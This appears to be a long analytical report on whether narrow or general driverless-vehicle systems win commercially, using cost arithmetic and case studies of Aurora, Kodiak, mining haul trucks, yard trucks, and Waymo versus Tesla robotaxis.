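Since the cost of the two ends is fixed, while the saving from having no driver grows with every highway mile, a hub-to-hub trip pays only beyond a certain length:

break-even distance = cost of the two local hauls / saving per highway mile

If the two local hauls cost $150 each and the driverless truck saves 50 cents a mile, the break-even distance is $300 / $0.50, or 600 miles. Both inputs are invented, but Aurora's target prices give some idea of the saving per mile. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports two of these prices. Aurora aims to charge more than $2 a mile to haul freight with its own trucks, operating authority and insurance. It aims to charge more than 85 cents a mile when a carrier buys its own trucks and subscribes to the driving system and related services.

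American carriers spend roughly a dollar a mile on a driver's wages and benefits, so a subscriber paying 85 cents a mile would save about 15 cents. With $300 of local hauls, a trip would have to be 2,000 miles long to break even, which is twice the length of Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix.

Driverless trucks could save time as well as wages. Federal rules allow a truck driver 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour break. At an average of 60 mph, the 1,000 miles to Phoenix take almost 17 hours of driving, so a lone driver arrives about 27 hours after setting out. A driverless truck could arrive 10 hours earlier and start another trip, spreading the cost of the tractor over more miles. If that were worth another 35 cents a mile, the saving would be 50 cents again, and the break-even distance would be 600 miles.

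The $300 may also be too high, because in an ordinary trip somebody drives the local miles too. Only the extra cost of using separate drivers and tractors, plus the yard work, should count. The result is very sensitive to both figures:

| Extra cost of the two ends | Saving of $0.15 a mile | Saving of $0.50 a mile | Saving of $1.00 a mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 333 miles | 100 miles | 50 miles |
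| $150 | 1,000 miles | 300 miles | 150 miles |
| $300 | 2,000 miles | 600 miles | 300 miles |

McKinsey warns about routes under 100 miles, but most of the break-even distances in this table are longer than that. With a saving of 50 cents a mile, a 100-mile trip breaks even only if the two ends add no more than $50 in costs.

Robert Brown, a vice president at Bot Auto, which hauls freight with its own self-driving trucks, made the same point to Transport Topics without giving a calculation. He said that the short hauls at either end use up the margin "really quick", and that not much freight runs from hub to hub. A direct-to-customer truck has no local hauls to pay for, so it can in principle save money on a trip of any length, provided the savings cover the extra cost of making it safe on streets.

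### Aurora's record

Aurora began running trucks between Dallas and Houston with no driver behind the wheel in April 2025. Within weeks, Paccar, which makes the Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks Aurora was using, asked it to put an observer back in the cab, and Aurora agreed. Aurora still counted these trips as driverless, on the grounds that the software did all the driving. That may be reasonable for judging the technology but not the business, because Aurora was still paying someone to sit in the truck.

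The conditions in which the trucks were allowed to drive then expanded quickly. By the third quarter of 2025, Aurora had reported more than 100,000 driverless miles and was adding a route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. It added night driving and then the 1,000-mile run to Phoenix. In February 2026 it announced a network of 10 routes, three times as many as before, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026). Aurora said on its *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that its trucks could now also run driverless in rain, fog and heavy wind. Paxton puts Aurora's total at 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026.

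Aurora has been slower to expand to customers' sites. On the same call, it said it had started deliveries in support of several customer sites, but with a person aboard to supervise the system. Urmson says Aurora always intended to drive all the way to customers' sites, and that running between its own terminals was part of building up the operation.

In July 2026 Aurora removed the observer by changing trucks. It bought tractors from International Motors and hired Roush Industries, an engineering company, to fit them with Aurora's second-generation hardware, which Aurora expects to cost half as much as the first. Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, repeated that month that Paccar was not ready to take people out of its trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Paccar's caution, rather than the software's ability or customers' wishes,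 had therefore been the main limit on Aurora's service for more than a year.

The fleet has stayed small. In late 2025 Aurora expected to finish the year with 10 trucks operating driverlessly (Transport Topics, *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*, 2025). On 29 July 2026 Urmson told analysts that Aurora had 25, "a handful" of them new Internationals. Paccar still wanted a person aboard its trucks, so probably only that handful had nobody in them.

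Aurora aimed to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) said that customers had already reserved all of them and that Roush would be building trucks at an annual rate of 1,000 by October. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) said Roush would reach that rate by the end of the year. A thousand trucks a year is about 83 a month, so three months at full speed would produce about 250 trucks, but a factory that reached full speed only in December could easily fall short of 200.

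Revenue gives a rough check on how fast the trucks are arriving:

| 2026 | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $1 million | $222 million |
| Second quarter | $2 million | $270 million |
| Third quarter | $3 million | about $240 million |
| Fourth quarter, as Aurora forecast in July | $8 million | no forecast |

Wilder (2026) reports the third-quarter revenue in *Analysts' Recent Ratings Changes for Aurora Innovation (AUR)*, along with a loss of 12 cents a share, which works out to about $240 million. Three investment firms lowered their price targets for Aurora's shares the day after the results, although two of them still recommended buying the shares.

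In July Aurora had confirmed a revenue forecast of $14 million to $16 million for the year. It had brought in $6 million by the end of September, so it needed at least $8 million in the last quarter to meet the forecast, nearly three times the third quarter's $3 million. 中财网 reports that Aurora expected 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $100,000 per truck per quarter. At that rate, 30 trucks would bring in $3 million in a quarter, and reaching $8 million would take an average of 80 trucks working throughout the final quarter.

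Not all of this revenue comes from driverless trips. At Aurora's target price of $2 a mile, the 440,000 driverless miles up to June 2026 would have earned less than $1 million over 14 months, but the company took in $2 million in the second quarter alone. Unless it charged far more than its target, much of the money must have come from freight it moved with people in the cab ready to drive.

Aurora is also far from covering its costs at these prices. A truck would have to drive about 200,000 miles a year, or nearly 550 miles every day, to earn $400,000 at $2 a mile. A subscription truck that drove as far would bring in $170,000 at 85 cents a mile. Aurora spent $211 million on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, or $844 million at an annual rate. It would need about 5,000 subscription trucks to cover that expense alone.

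Hirschbach Motor Lines, the largest prospective buyer, plans to put 500 Aurora trucks into service in 2027 and 2028. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, and Aurora warns investors that customers' intentions may not become binding orders. In October Aurora predicted that its 2027 revenue would be 150 percent above the late-2026 level, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). If that level is the planned $80 million a year, 2027 revenue would be about $200 million, roughly a quarter of the $816 million Aurora lost in 2025.

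Aurora could still succeed. It had almost $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its operations used $225 million that quarter, and at that rate the money would last a little over five quarters. But Aurora will depend on investors' patience for some time, as Embark and TuSimple did.

### Do customers want hubs?

Developers now criticise hubs openly. Ron, whose old company had a person drive the ends of the beer run, told Transport Topics that hub-to-hub has a place but won't lead to large-scale use, and called it "crutches for autonomy". Urmson said that going to customers' sites is "clearly the right answer". David Liu, the chief executive of PlusAI, which plans to launch factory-built autonomous trucks in 2027, said that fleets want to keep their existing infrastructure and maintenance networks and add a virtual driver.

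Daimler Truck and Volvo have been more cautious. Torc, a Daimler subsidiary, planned its first driverless product around hub-to-hub routes. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, the Volvo Group's self-driving business, built its American freight service around the same kind of route. Its trucks use Aurora's software, and it intends to start running them driverless in the first quarter of 2027. The founder of Kodiak, another developer, also puts highway work first.

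Torc plans to launch with a hub-based service, but its chief commercial officer, Andrew Culhane, told Transport Topics that the industry really wants freight to move as it does today, only "better, faster, cheaper, safer", and that carriers find hubs less appealing than delivery to customers' sites. These views are hard to reconcile with the plan unless Torc regards hubs as a starting point rather than the final product. Hardly anyone argues that freight should always pass through hubs, so most of the disagreement among the companies may be over whether a hub service is worth selling in the meantime.

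The answer depends partly on who is selling. A truck maker would have a lot to lose from a crash on a city street because it has a reputation and a large existing business to protect. It also earns money from ordinary trucks while it waits. A start-up that depends on investors' money has to promise a bigger market than long-distance hub-to-hub freight, which is much smaller than the freight market as a whole. Neither position is strong evidence of what customers would choose.

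Everyone Transport Topics quotes on the subject works for a developer. Their claims about customers are plausible, and the break-even arithmetic supports them, but shippers and carriers might describe what they want differently. A grocery chain with big distribution centres beside the interstate already has something close to a hub at each end, so for that customer the two models are nearly the same. A truck that could handle one short access road would serve it as well as a truck that could cross a city.

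Gatik shows that a driverless truck system can be narrow and still deliver directly to customers. It runs medium-sized driverless trucks on what the industry calls the middle mile, typically fixed trips between a retailer's warehouse and its shops. The trucks use local streets and stop at the customer's own sites, but only on routes that Gatik has prepared. Richard Steiner, who handles government relations for Gatik, says the company would have no business if large retail and grocery customers didn't need it to fill gaps in their supply chains. Such a system can work in fewer places than a highway truck with ten routes across the Sun Belt, the southern United States.

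### California

California used to refuse permits for autonomous vehicles weighing more than about 10,000 pounds, which kept self-driving trucks off its roads. New rules in 2026 made permits available for these vehicles, but developers must first test with a driver aboard, so the change did not immediately put driverless trucks on the state's highways. By July, Aurora had applied to begin this testing.

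California matters because of its ports and its location. A driverless truck from Texas has to stop in Arizona because of the law, not because of its software or its maker's preference. A human driver then takes the load from Phoenix to Los Angeles, which is less than 400 miles and the last quarter or so of the journey.

The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, have sued over the rules and campaigned for a law that would require a trained person in every heavy autonomous truck. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed bills that would have required this in 2023 and 2024. Such a law would damage both business models. A carrier that paid 85 cents a mile for the software and a dollar for a driver would save nothing on labour, so no route would be long enough to break even unless the software saved enough in other ways. A company in that position might give up on trucks altogether,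 and its failure would not show whether customers preferred hubs.

### Which hypothesis fits

The evidence best fits the view that limits are a first step. Aurora expanded from one route to ten, from daytime to night, and from fair weather to rain and fog, with customers paying for freight throughout. Its routes are also long, which fits the calculation that short trips between hubs are less worthwhile. If narrowness were a lasting advantage, Aurora would have had less reason to keep adding conditions once its first highway route worked, and far less reason to start work on customers' sites.

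But the most important part of the prediction, the step from depot to loading dock, is still mostly at the planning stage. Nearly all of the growth has been onto more highways. Aurora has reported supervised deliveries to loading docks, and Waabi is waiting for Volvo's truck to be ready before it runs without a driver. One successful trip through local streets is weak evidence, since TuSimple drove from a rail yard to a distribution centre in 2021 and was gone from American roads two years later.

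The case gives little support to the third view, that general systems win outright. Waabi is the closest example, because it designed its system for highways and surface streets and wants to skip the hub stage. Aurora says its software can drive passenger cars as well as trucks. But both systems only drive, and a company could win the whole freight market with software that can do nothing else.

It is also possible that driverless trucking is a bad business for now, in either form. Aurora's customers pay a small fraction of what the service costs to provide, and investors pay the rest. At such prices a carrier can try a driverless truck without deciding whether it would pay the full cost, so growing demand is weak evidence of what the market prefers. Aurora has 25 trucks in a country with millions of heavy trucks, so a few enthusiastic carriers are enough to fill its order book. Steiner called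 autonomous trucks "a relative drop in the bucket" compared with the existing workforce.

Volvo may provide a better test. Its hub-to-hub service and Aurora's planned direct-to-customer service use the same driving software in the same part of the country, so software quality would explain less of any difference in their results than it usually does. If Volvo keeps its customers and makes a profit once Aurora's trucks can reach the same loading docks with nobody aboard, that would be evidence that the hub is worth paying for. If the customers leave, or Volvo starts driving to the docks itself, the hub was a temporary stage on the way to direct delivery.

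## Case history: driverless vehicles in mines, yards and on private roads

Mining companies were hauling rock in driverless trucks while highway developers were still planning their first driverless trips. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy machinery, brought its first commercial system to market in 2008, 13 years before TuSimple's run from Tucson to Phoenix. Mines, ports, freight yards and private roads are closed sites, where the owner controls who enters. They are the best places to look for narrow driving systems that customers have paid for over many years. Success there is less surprising, though, because a system's limits matter least to customers on these sites.

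### What a closed site changes

Everyone inside a mine has a reason to be there, and mines train their workers to behave predictably around driverless trucks. The trucks repeat a loop between a shovel and a crusher or waste dump, on roads with no commuters. A mine operates mainly under one safety authority, whereas a driverless highway truck may have to stop at a state line because the rules change there. Mine trucks also move slowly enough that stopping is nearly always safe when the software can't identify something.

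The owner can also make the other vehicles easier to detect. In a typical mine system, surveyors map the roads, and a central computer gives each truck a destination and a course. The truck finds its position by satellite and stays within a stretch of road the computer has reserved for it. Graders, bulldozers and pickups carry units that broadcast their positions, so the computer can stop a truck when another vehicle enters the stretch reserved for that truck. The shovel operator marks the spot where the truck should wait for its load. Lidar and radar on the truck scan for obstacles that aren't on the map, such as a fallen rock. If the truck loses its radio link, it stops.

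A mine truck receives by radio much of the information that a highway truck has to work out from its own sensors. Some sites build even more of the guidance into the route. At BMW's Dingolfing plant in Germany, newly built cars drive themselves out of the assembly hall with the help of lidar units beside the route. In Rotterdam, driverless carriers have moved containers since 1993 with good engineering but very little AI, by following markers in the ground in an area closed to people.

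Preparing a mine for driverless trucks adds to their cost. The mine needs wireless coverage across a pit that changes shape with every blast, and its staff have to keep the map up to date. It also needs people in a control room, equipment on all the other vehicles, and new rules about who may go where. The roads have to be cleaner, because a driverless truck may stop for a rock that a driver would steer around. A company that has done this work at one mine has to do most of it again at the next.

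The fleet at a site therefore has to be large enough to cover the cost of preparing it:

trucks needed = site cost / (years × yearly saving per truck − equipment cost per truck)

Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing a mine costs $30 million and equipping each truck costs $1 million. A truck that runs day and night needs about four drivers, so at $150,000 each the mine saves $600,000 a year per truck. Over five years that is $3 million per truck, or $2 million after paying for the equipment, so the mine needs 15 trucks to break even. A quarry with five trucks would recover only a third of the preparation cost. If preparing the quarry cost $5 million instead, three trucks would be enough.

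The formula has no term for handovers because a mine has hardly any. The load travels from the shovel to the crusher, both inside the fence, so the system can complete the whole haul within its operating area. A hub-to-hub truck has to hand over its load partway through the journey.

### Mines

In April 2026, Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class, a truck with a 290-tonne payload at Barrick's Nevada Gold Mines. Customers have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes with Komatsu's driverless system, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*. If every load were 290 tonnes, that would be about 40 million trips. The trucks work in North and South America, Australia and Europe, and more than 500 of them are the same basic model.

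Caterpillar, Komatsu's main rival, had roughly 700 driverless trucks in mines at the end of 2024 and planned to have more than 2,000 by 2030. EACON, a Chinese company founded in 2018, claims more than 3,000, which would make its fleet the largest by number of vehicles. But Chinese mines often use much smaller trucks. If EACON's trucks carried an average of 70 tonnes, the whole fleet could carry about 210,000 tonnes, less than the 290,000 tonnes that a thousand trucks like the one in Nevada could carry.

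Fleet totals and tonnages show that mines keep buying, but not how much better the trucks are than drivers. Mine operators have published some figures of their own, and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed the port industry:

| Who measured | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto, for 2017 | Its Australian iron ore mines | About 700 more working hours per truck, and loading and hauling costs about 15 percent lower per unit |
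| Fortescue | Its Australian iron ore mines | Productivity about 30 percent higher |
| McKinsey, in 2018 | Automated container ports | Operating costs 15 to 35 percent lower, but productivity 7 to 15 percent lower |

Rio Tinto's 700 hours are about 8 percent of a year, a believable gain for a truck that doesn't stop for meals or shift changes. An operator's figures are better evidence than a manufacturer's because the operator loses money if the system doesn't work. Still, both mining companies had publicly committed to automation, and a mine that reorganises its roads and dispatching for driverless trucks might have gained something from the reorganisation alone.

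The port result covers automated cranes as well as vehicles, so it doesn't isolate the effect of driverless vehicles. But it shows that automation doesn't guarantee higher output, even on a closed site. A port can save enough on wages to justify automation even if the equipment moves fewer containers an hour, as long as ships don't wait too long.

Rio Tinto said in early 2018 that its driverless trucks had caused no injuries since their introduction, but other mines have had collisions. In 2014 a driverless truck and a water cart with a driver collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia. The water cart's driver did not know which way the truck would turn, and the state regulator criticised how the mine had managed changes to the roads in the control system. In 2019 two driverless trucks hit each other at low speed at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, and press reports blamed a Wi-Fi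 outage. Both collisions resulted at least partly from problems with the extra systems and procedures that a closed site needs, rather than with the trucks' ability to drive.

Data from mines could settle the safety question better than any other data. Forty million trips, far more than any highway fleet has made, are enough to measure a crash rate of one in a million. But mining companies would have to publish every serious collision, with the trucks and software versions involved, and the total number of trips.

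### Slow growth and a small market

Komatsu took 18 years to reach 1,000 trucks, an average of about 55 a year. Growth has sped up, since Komatsu had commissioned about 700 by early 2024 and the last 300 took only about two years. EACON's total, if correct, took eight years. Adoption looks slow for a technology that supposedly had the easy version of the problem. This may be partly because mines keep large trucks for a long time, and a mine close to exhaustion has no reason to rebuild its road network for a new system.

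The cost of preparing a site helps explain why the early buyers were large iron ore companies with dozens of trucks and expensive labour in remote places. It is also a reason to doubt that the success at large mines will carry over to quarries and building sites. A supplier would first have to make preparation much cheaper, probably by relying less on maps and radio and more on the truck's own perception. Its software would then need more of the abilities that a road vehicle needs.

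Another objection, that one maker's system doesn't run another's trucks, is weaker than it was. Caterpillar has fitted its system to a Komatsu model, and the Roy Hill mine in Australia converted dozens of Caterpillar and Hitachi trucks to a system that neither company makes. The limit, which was partly commercial, had been a serious problem for mines with mixed fleets and had given the truck makers a hold over their customers.

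The market for driverless mining trucks is small, since the world has only tens of thousands of large mining trucks, while the United States alone has millions of heavy road trucks. An investor who wants a company to grow a hundredfold will look elsewhere, but that isn't evidence against narrow systems if mines are satisfied with them. A small market may even protect the existing suppliers, because a developer of broader systems has less to gain by entering it.

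Driverless mine trucks are weak evidence for the hypothesis of lasting limits, although they fit it. Komatsu has added driverless water trucks and more sites, but after 18 years its system still works only inside mines, and customers keep buying it. However, a truck carrying 290 tonnes is too wide and heavy for any public road, however good its software, so we can infer little from this about whether makers or buyers prefer limited software. The trucks also won their business from human drivers, and no general AI system has yet offered to do the same work for less.

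### Yards and robot arms

A freight yard is less closed than a mine, because visiting drivers come and go all day and people walk between the trailers. But vehicles move slowly and distances are short. Outrider, a company in Colorado, makes driverless electric trucks that move trailers between parking spaces and loading docks.

The truck receives a job from the software that manages the yard, drives to the trailer and reverses until the coupling locks. A robot arm behind the cab then uses cameras to find the trailer's air connector and attaches a hose to it, because the trailer's brakes stay on without air pressure. The truck raises the front of the trailer so that its legs clear the ground, tugs to check the coupling and pulls away. At its destination it reverses into place, lowers the trailer, removes the hose and leaves.

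The connectors sit at different heights and angles, and many are dirty or damaged. The Outrider truck therefore does a wider range of tasks than a highway truck, although it works in a narrower range of places. A highway truck's software can't connect a brake line, which is one reason freight hubs need staff. If machines like this became cheap and reliable, they would lower the cost of changing tractors at a hub, and two narrow systems together might do the work of one truck that drives from door to door.

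Companies developing driverless yard trucks have offered far more announcements than proof. Outrider has said that its early customers together operate more than a fifth of North America's yard trucks. That figure measures the size of the customers, since a company with 300 yard trucks can count as one while trying out a single driverless vehicle. A better measure would be the number of trucks doing paid work at each site with nobody aboard, and how often one needs human help. Until the companies publish those figures, driverless yard trucks show what the technology can do but provide little evidence of what buyers prefer.

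### Kodiak's detour

Kodiak is a more useful test than Komatsu because its trucks can legally and physically use public roads. Don Burnette, a co-founder of Otto, started the company in 2018 to automate highway freight. By 2020 it had 10 trucks, all with safety drivers. Its first customer for driverless trucks was Atlas Energy Solutions, which delivers sand for oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. Since December 2024, Kodiak's system has driven Atlas's trucks on private oilfield roads with no one in the cab.

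Atlas owns the trucks and had received the first two before 2025 began, according to Kodiak AI's *best of 2025*. It had 10 by the end of September 2025, 20 by the end of the year and 35 by the middle of 2026, but added only two in the next three months. Deliveries have been slower than Kodiak planned, even though the trucks run on private roads and have a committed buyer. Quartr's *Kodiak AI (KDK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* lists a target of 100 trucks delivered by the end of 2026. Kodiak now expects the total to be in the mid-40s by then and to reach 100 by the middle of 2027, according to *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026).

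The trucks had completed about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work by the end of September 2026, up from 10,700 at the end of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). With an average of about 30 trucks, the increase comes to just under six hours per truck per day. That is low for trucks that need no rest breaks, although Kodiak may not count loading or waiting time, and new trucks may not have started work as soon as Atlas received them.

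Kodiak had revenue of $3 million in the third quarter of 2026, including $500,000 from one-time defence work, and an operating loss of $50.4 million. Atlas's trucks brought in at most about $70,000 each on average that quarter, because Atlas can have paid no more than the remaining $2.5 million, and some of that probably came from highway freight with a person aboard. This narrow driverless service has a paying customer, but its revenue is still far from covering Kodiak's spending, most of which presumably goes towards much larger markets.

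### Back to the highway

Kodiak always intended to return to highways, and its chief financial officer, Surajit Datta, expects long-haul trucks to become a significant majority of its deployments. In the first of these, for IKEA, five trucks with no one in the cab will cover 219 miles of Interstate 45 each day, as part of a longer route from a distribution centre in Baytown, near Houston, to a shop in Frisco, north of Dallas. Berthiaume (2026), in *Ikea to debut autonomous middle-mile delivery*, calls this a move from a four-year pilot to full deployment. The deployment is full in that nobody will be aboard, but five trucks are a tiny part of IKEA's freight.

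Kodiak first promised the launch for the second half of 2026, then for the end of the year. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026), its trucks were completing the Interstate 45 run by late September without the safety observer taking control. The observer was still in the cab at the start of December. *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) described the company on 1 December as nearing its highway debut.

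The remaining work is mostly on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system can operate safely in stated conditions. Kodiak publishes the percentage of the claims and evidence that is materially complete, which rose from 84 percent in February to 91 percent in July and 99 percent by the end of October. This is more informative than a launch date alone, but it measures how much work Kodiak has finished rather than how much risk is left, so the last percent could contain the hardest work. Kodiak says it won't launch until the case is complete.

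Kodiak uses one AI architecture for all its work but writes a separate safety case for each operating environment, with the highway case building on the oilfield one (Kodiak AI, 2026). Where its trucks can operate therefore depends less on the model than on what Kodiak has shown to be safe. Two years in the oilfield tested the backup brakes and steering, the maintenance routine and the remote support staff, which a highway truck also needs, so part of the money spent on the narrow system also helped pay for a broader one.

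They tested much less of what makes highways difficult. Under the earlier dry-road braking assumptions, a truck stops in about 15 metres at 20 mph, compared with 120 metres at 65 mph. A truck could drive around an oilfield for years without needing to recognise a person 200 metres ahead. The closed site helped prepare the company's operations more than its perception software, which has had to be trained for highways through supervised driving and simulation.

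DTL Transport signed a binding agreement to put Kodiak's system in 75 of its own long-haul trucks, a firmer commitment than Aurora's memorandum with Hirschbach. Another 100 trucks for Atlas and five for IKEA bring the total to 180, out of the 200 driverless trucks Kodiak wants in commercial operation by the end of 2027. More than half of the 180 would still be in the oilfield. Kodiak is aiming for 5,000 trucks by the end of 2029, and most of those would have to run on highways.

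Kodiak may need new investors before it reaches the larger market. It had $114 million in cash and securities at the end of September and expected to use $42 million to $44 million in the following quarter. At that rate the money would last about eight months, so the need to raise funds adds to the pressure to reach that market. A company that could cover its costs with oilfield revenue would have more freedom to stay in the oilfields.

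Kodiak clearly plans to use closed sites as a first step, but all of its driverless trucks in commercial service still run on them. Success on Interstate 45 would broaden Kodiak's business but might not change what Atlas buys. Atlas needs sand delivered to its customers' wells and gains nothing from a truck that can also drive to Houston at 65 mph, unless highway sales eventually make the system cheaper.

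## A matched comparison: Waymo and Tesla driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a harder test for limited systems than oilfield sand trucks, which can stay on private roads, because taxi passengers want to choose where they go. They are also a useful test because two American companies sell nearly the same ride but began with opposite approaches. Waymo, majority-owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, prepares its system for one area at a time and proves that it works there. Tesla, the electric car maker, aims to build software that can drive anywhere using only cameras.

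Waymo's service is still much larger than Tesla's, but this is weak evidence for the narrow approach. Both companies' driverless taxis run only inside mapped boundaries, and Waymo started much earlier.

### Two routes to an empty driver's seat

Waymo's cars carry lidar, radar and cameras. The company takes each new city through roughly the same stages:

1. People drive the cars around the area, and Waymo turns the recordings into a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights.
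2. The software drives with a trained specialist behind the wheel, while engineers look for local problems such as odd junctions or unfamiliar weather.
3. Once Waymo is satisfied with the safety evidence, it removes the specialist and carries its own employees.
4. It admits members of the public, usually a few at a time, and then widens the boundary.

The map marks where stop lines are, so the software can anticipate one even when a lorry is hiding it. The cars still have to detect roadworks and double-parked vans for themselves.

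Tesla begins with its customers:

1. It sells cars with a feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives while the owner watches the road and takes over when necessary.
2. The cars send back video of useful moments, such as an owner braking suddenly.
3. Tesla trains a neural network on selected clips to turn camera images into steering, braking and acceleration.
4. It sends the improved software to owners and repeats the process.
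5. To start a taxi service, it picks an area, runs cars there with a safety monitor aboard, and later removes the monitor.

The first four steps don't depend on the city. Tesla's customers also pay for the cars and supervise them, so Tesla gets data from billions of miles that Waymo would have to pay for. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says the results prove wrong the experts who insisted on lidar, radar and high-definition maps, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

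*Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls the idea of growing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". An assistance system that seems nearly perfect to its owner could still be far from ready for a driverless fleet. Suppose the system needs a human to take over once every 10,000 miles. Its owner might drive that far in a year and see only one failure. A taxi fleet driving 6 million miles a week would need 600 takeovers a week, with nobody in the driver's seat.

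### Rides, miles and registered cars

Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, gives later figures of 250,000 in April 2025, more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March. On 17 November, a spokesperson still gave the figure as "over half a million trips each week", although Waymo had grown from 11 cities in April to 15 by late October. Its weekly driverless mileage also rose, from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by 24 November.

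Data from California's regulator explain part of the gap. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in the state in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides. Nearly 48 percent of the miles had no passenger, up from 41 percent. Waymo gave a record of about 357,000 rides a week in September, only 8 percent above April's peak.

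Rides in California averaged 4.25 miles. If the same pattern held nationally, 6 million miles a week would mean about 735,000 rides. FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000. Waymo is therefore probably still growing, but more slowly than its mileage suggests. FutureSearch thinks Waymo is very unlikely to reach its target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

Tesla missed its early targets by more. Before the Austin launch in June 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted about 1,000 taxis "within a few months", according to InsideEVs. The first rides without a monitor came only in January 2026. In May a new Texas law produced the first official count, which Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported. By November the order had reversed:

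| Measure | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles registered in Texas, 28 May 2026 | 577 | 42 |
| Vehicles registered in Texas, 17 November 2026 | 1,321 | 1,507 |
| Driverless miles a week in Austin | 406,000 (second-quarter average) | 438,000 (week to 18 October) |
| Driverless miles a week, all cities | 3.9 million (second-quarter average) | 558,000 (best week, as of late October) |

The November registrations come from IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), which warns that a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. Just over half of Tesla's registrations were Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the Cybercab total had passed 1,100 by 26 November, but that riders had spotted only 518 of them.

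Counts of cars in use can also be unreliable. In September, *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported that only eight Tesla taxis had been active in Austin over seven days. Four weeks later, Tesla reported 438,000 miles there in one week. Eight cars would have had to drive about 55,000 miles each to cover that distance, so either the fleet had grown enormously in a month or the count had missed most of the cars.

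Mileage is a better guide than registrations to the number of working cars. Waymo had 3,871 vehicles in June, and each averaged about 1,000 miles a week. At that rate, Tesla would have needed about 550 cars to cover the miles it drove in its best week. That is about 42% of the 1,306 cars it had registered in Texas by mid-November, before it registered the latest batch.

Musk said of the Austin figures that the race "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that the comparison covered only one city and set Tesla's best week against Waymo's average for the spring. Austin also seems to have supplied nearly four-fifths of Tesla's driverless miles, even though the system is meant to drive anywhere.

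Still, Tesla is growing much faster. Musk said in the summer that its mileage was rising by more than 10 percent a week. At 10 percent, Tesla would take about 25 weeks from mid-October to reach the 6 million miles that Waymo was driving in November. Few fleets keep up such a rate once they are large. Tesla announced on 2 December that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include miles with a monitor aboard.

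### Too many differences

Waymo's lead is weak evidence about the effect of narrowness, because the companies differ in many other ways. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, more than five years before Tesla carried anyone without a monitor. With that head start, Waymo might well be ahead whichever method it used.

Sensors are a separate choice from territory. A company could fit lidar to a car meant to go anywhere, or confine a camera-only car to one suburb. If lidar explains why Waymo could remove its drivers sooner, the lesson is about hardware rather than territory. Cameras are cheap and Tesla builds its own cars, so its approach also has a cost advantage, though this may not show until both fleets are large.

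Neither company depends on fares to survive. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, according to its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Tesla can draw on a car business that took in $20.5 billion in the second quarter (Tesla, 2026). Neither reports its taxi service's profit separately, so the strictest measure of commercial success, profit, isn't available for either.

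### One company, two products

A comparison within Tesla avoids most of these problems. Tesla sells a supervised driving feature across North America and in several other countries, including the Netherlands, where it won approval in April 2026, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). The feature is general in that it works on most roads an owner is likely to use, but it is limited by the need for a human to watch it.

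Tesla's driverless taxis use the same basic approach as its driver-supervised cars, with cameras and no lidar, but when Tesla removed the driver, it limited where the cars could operate. The service started in a small part of Austin, and Musk had said Tesla would keep to the areas it considered safest. It has since expanded to more of Texas and to Florida, always within defined service areas. Tesla certified its Texas taxis as Level 4, after previously classifying its cars as Level 2, at which a driver must supervise throughout, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). Tesla did not claim Level 5, the level with no designed-in restrictions.

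The likely reason is that mistakes have more serious consequences without a driver. When an owner corrects a mistake in time, Tesla suffers almost no harm, but a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct it. On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call, Musk said, "If we injure even one person, it'll be worldwide headline news". He expected regulators to clamp down immediately if that happened, and described avoiding harm as the constraint on growth. Tesla, though committed to general software, therefore limited where its taxis operate for much the same reason as Waymo. That decision is better evidence for the value of limits than Waymo's lead is, though it can't show that the limits will last.

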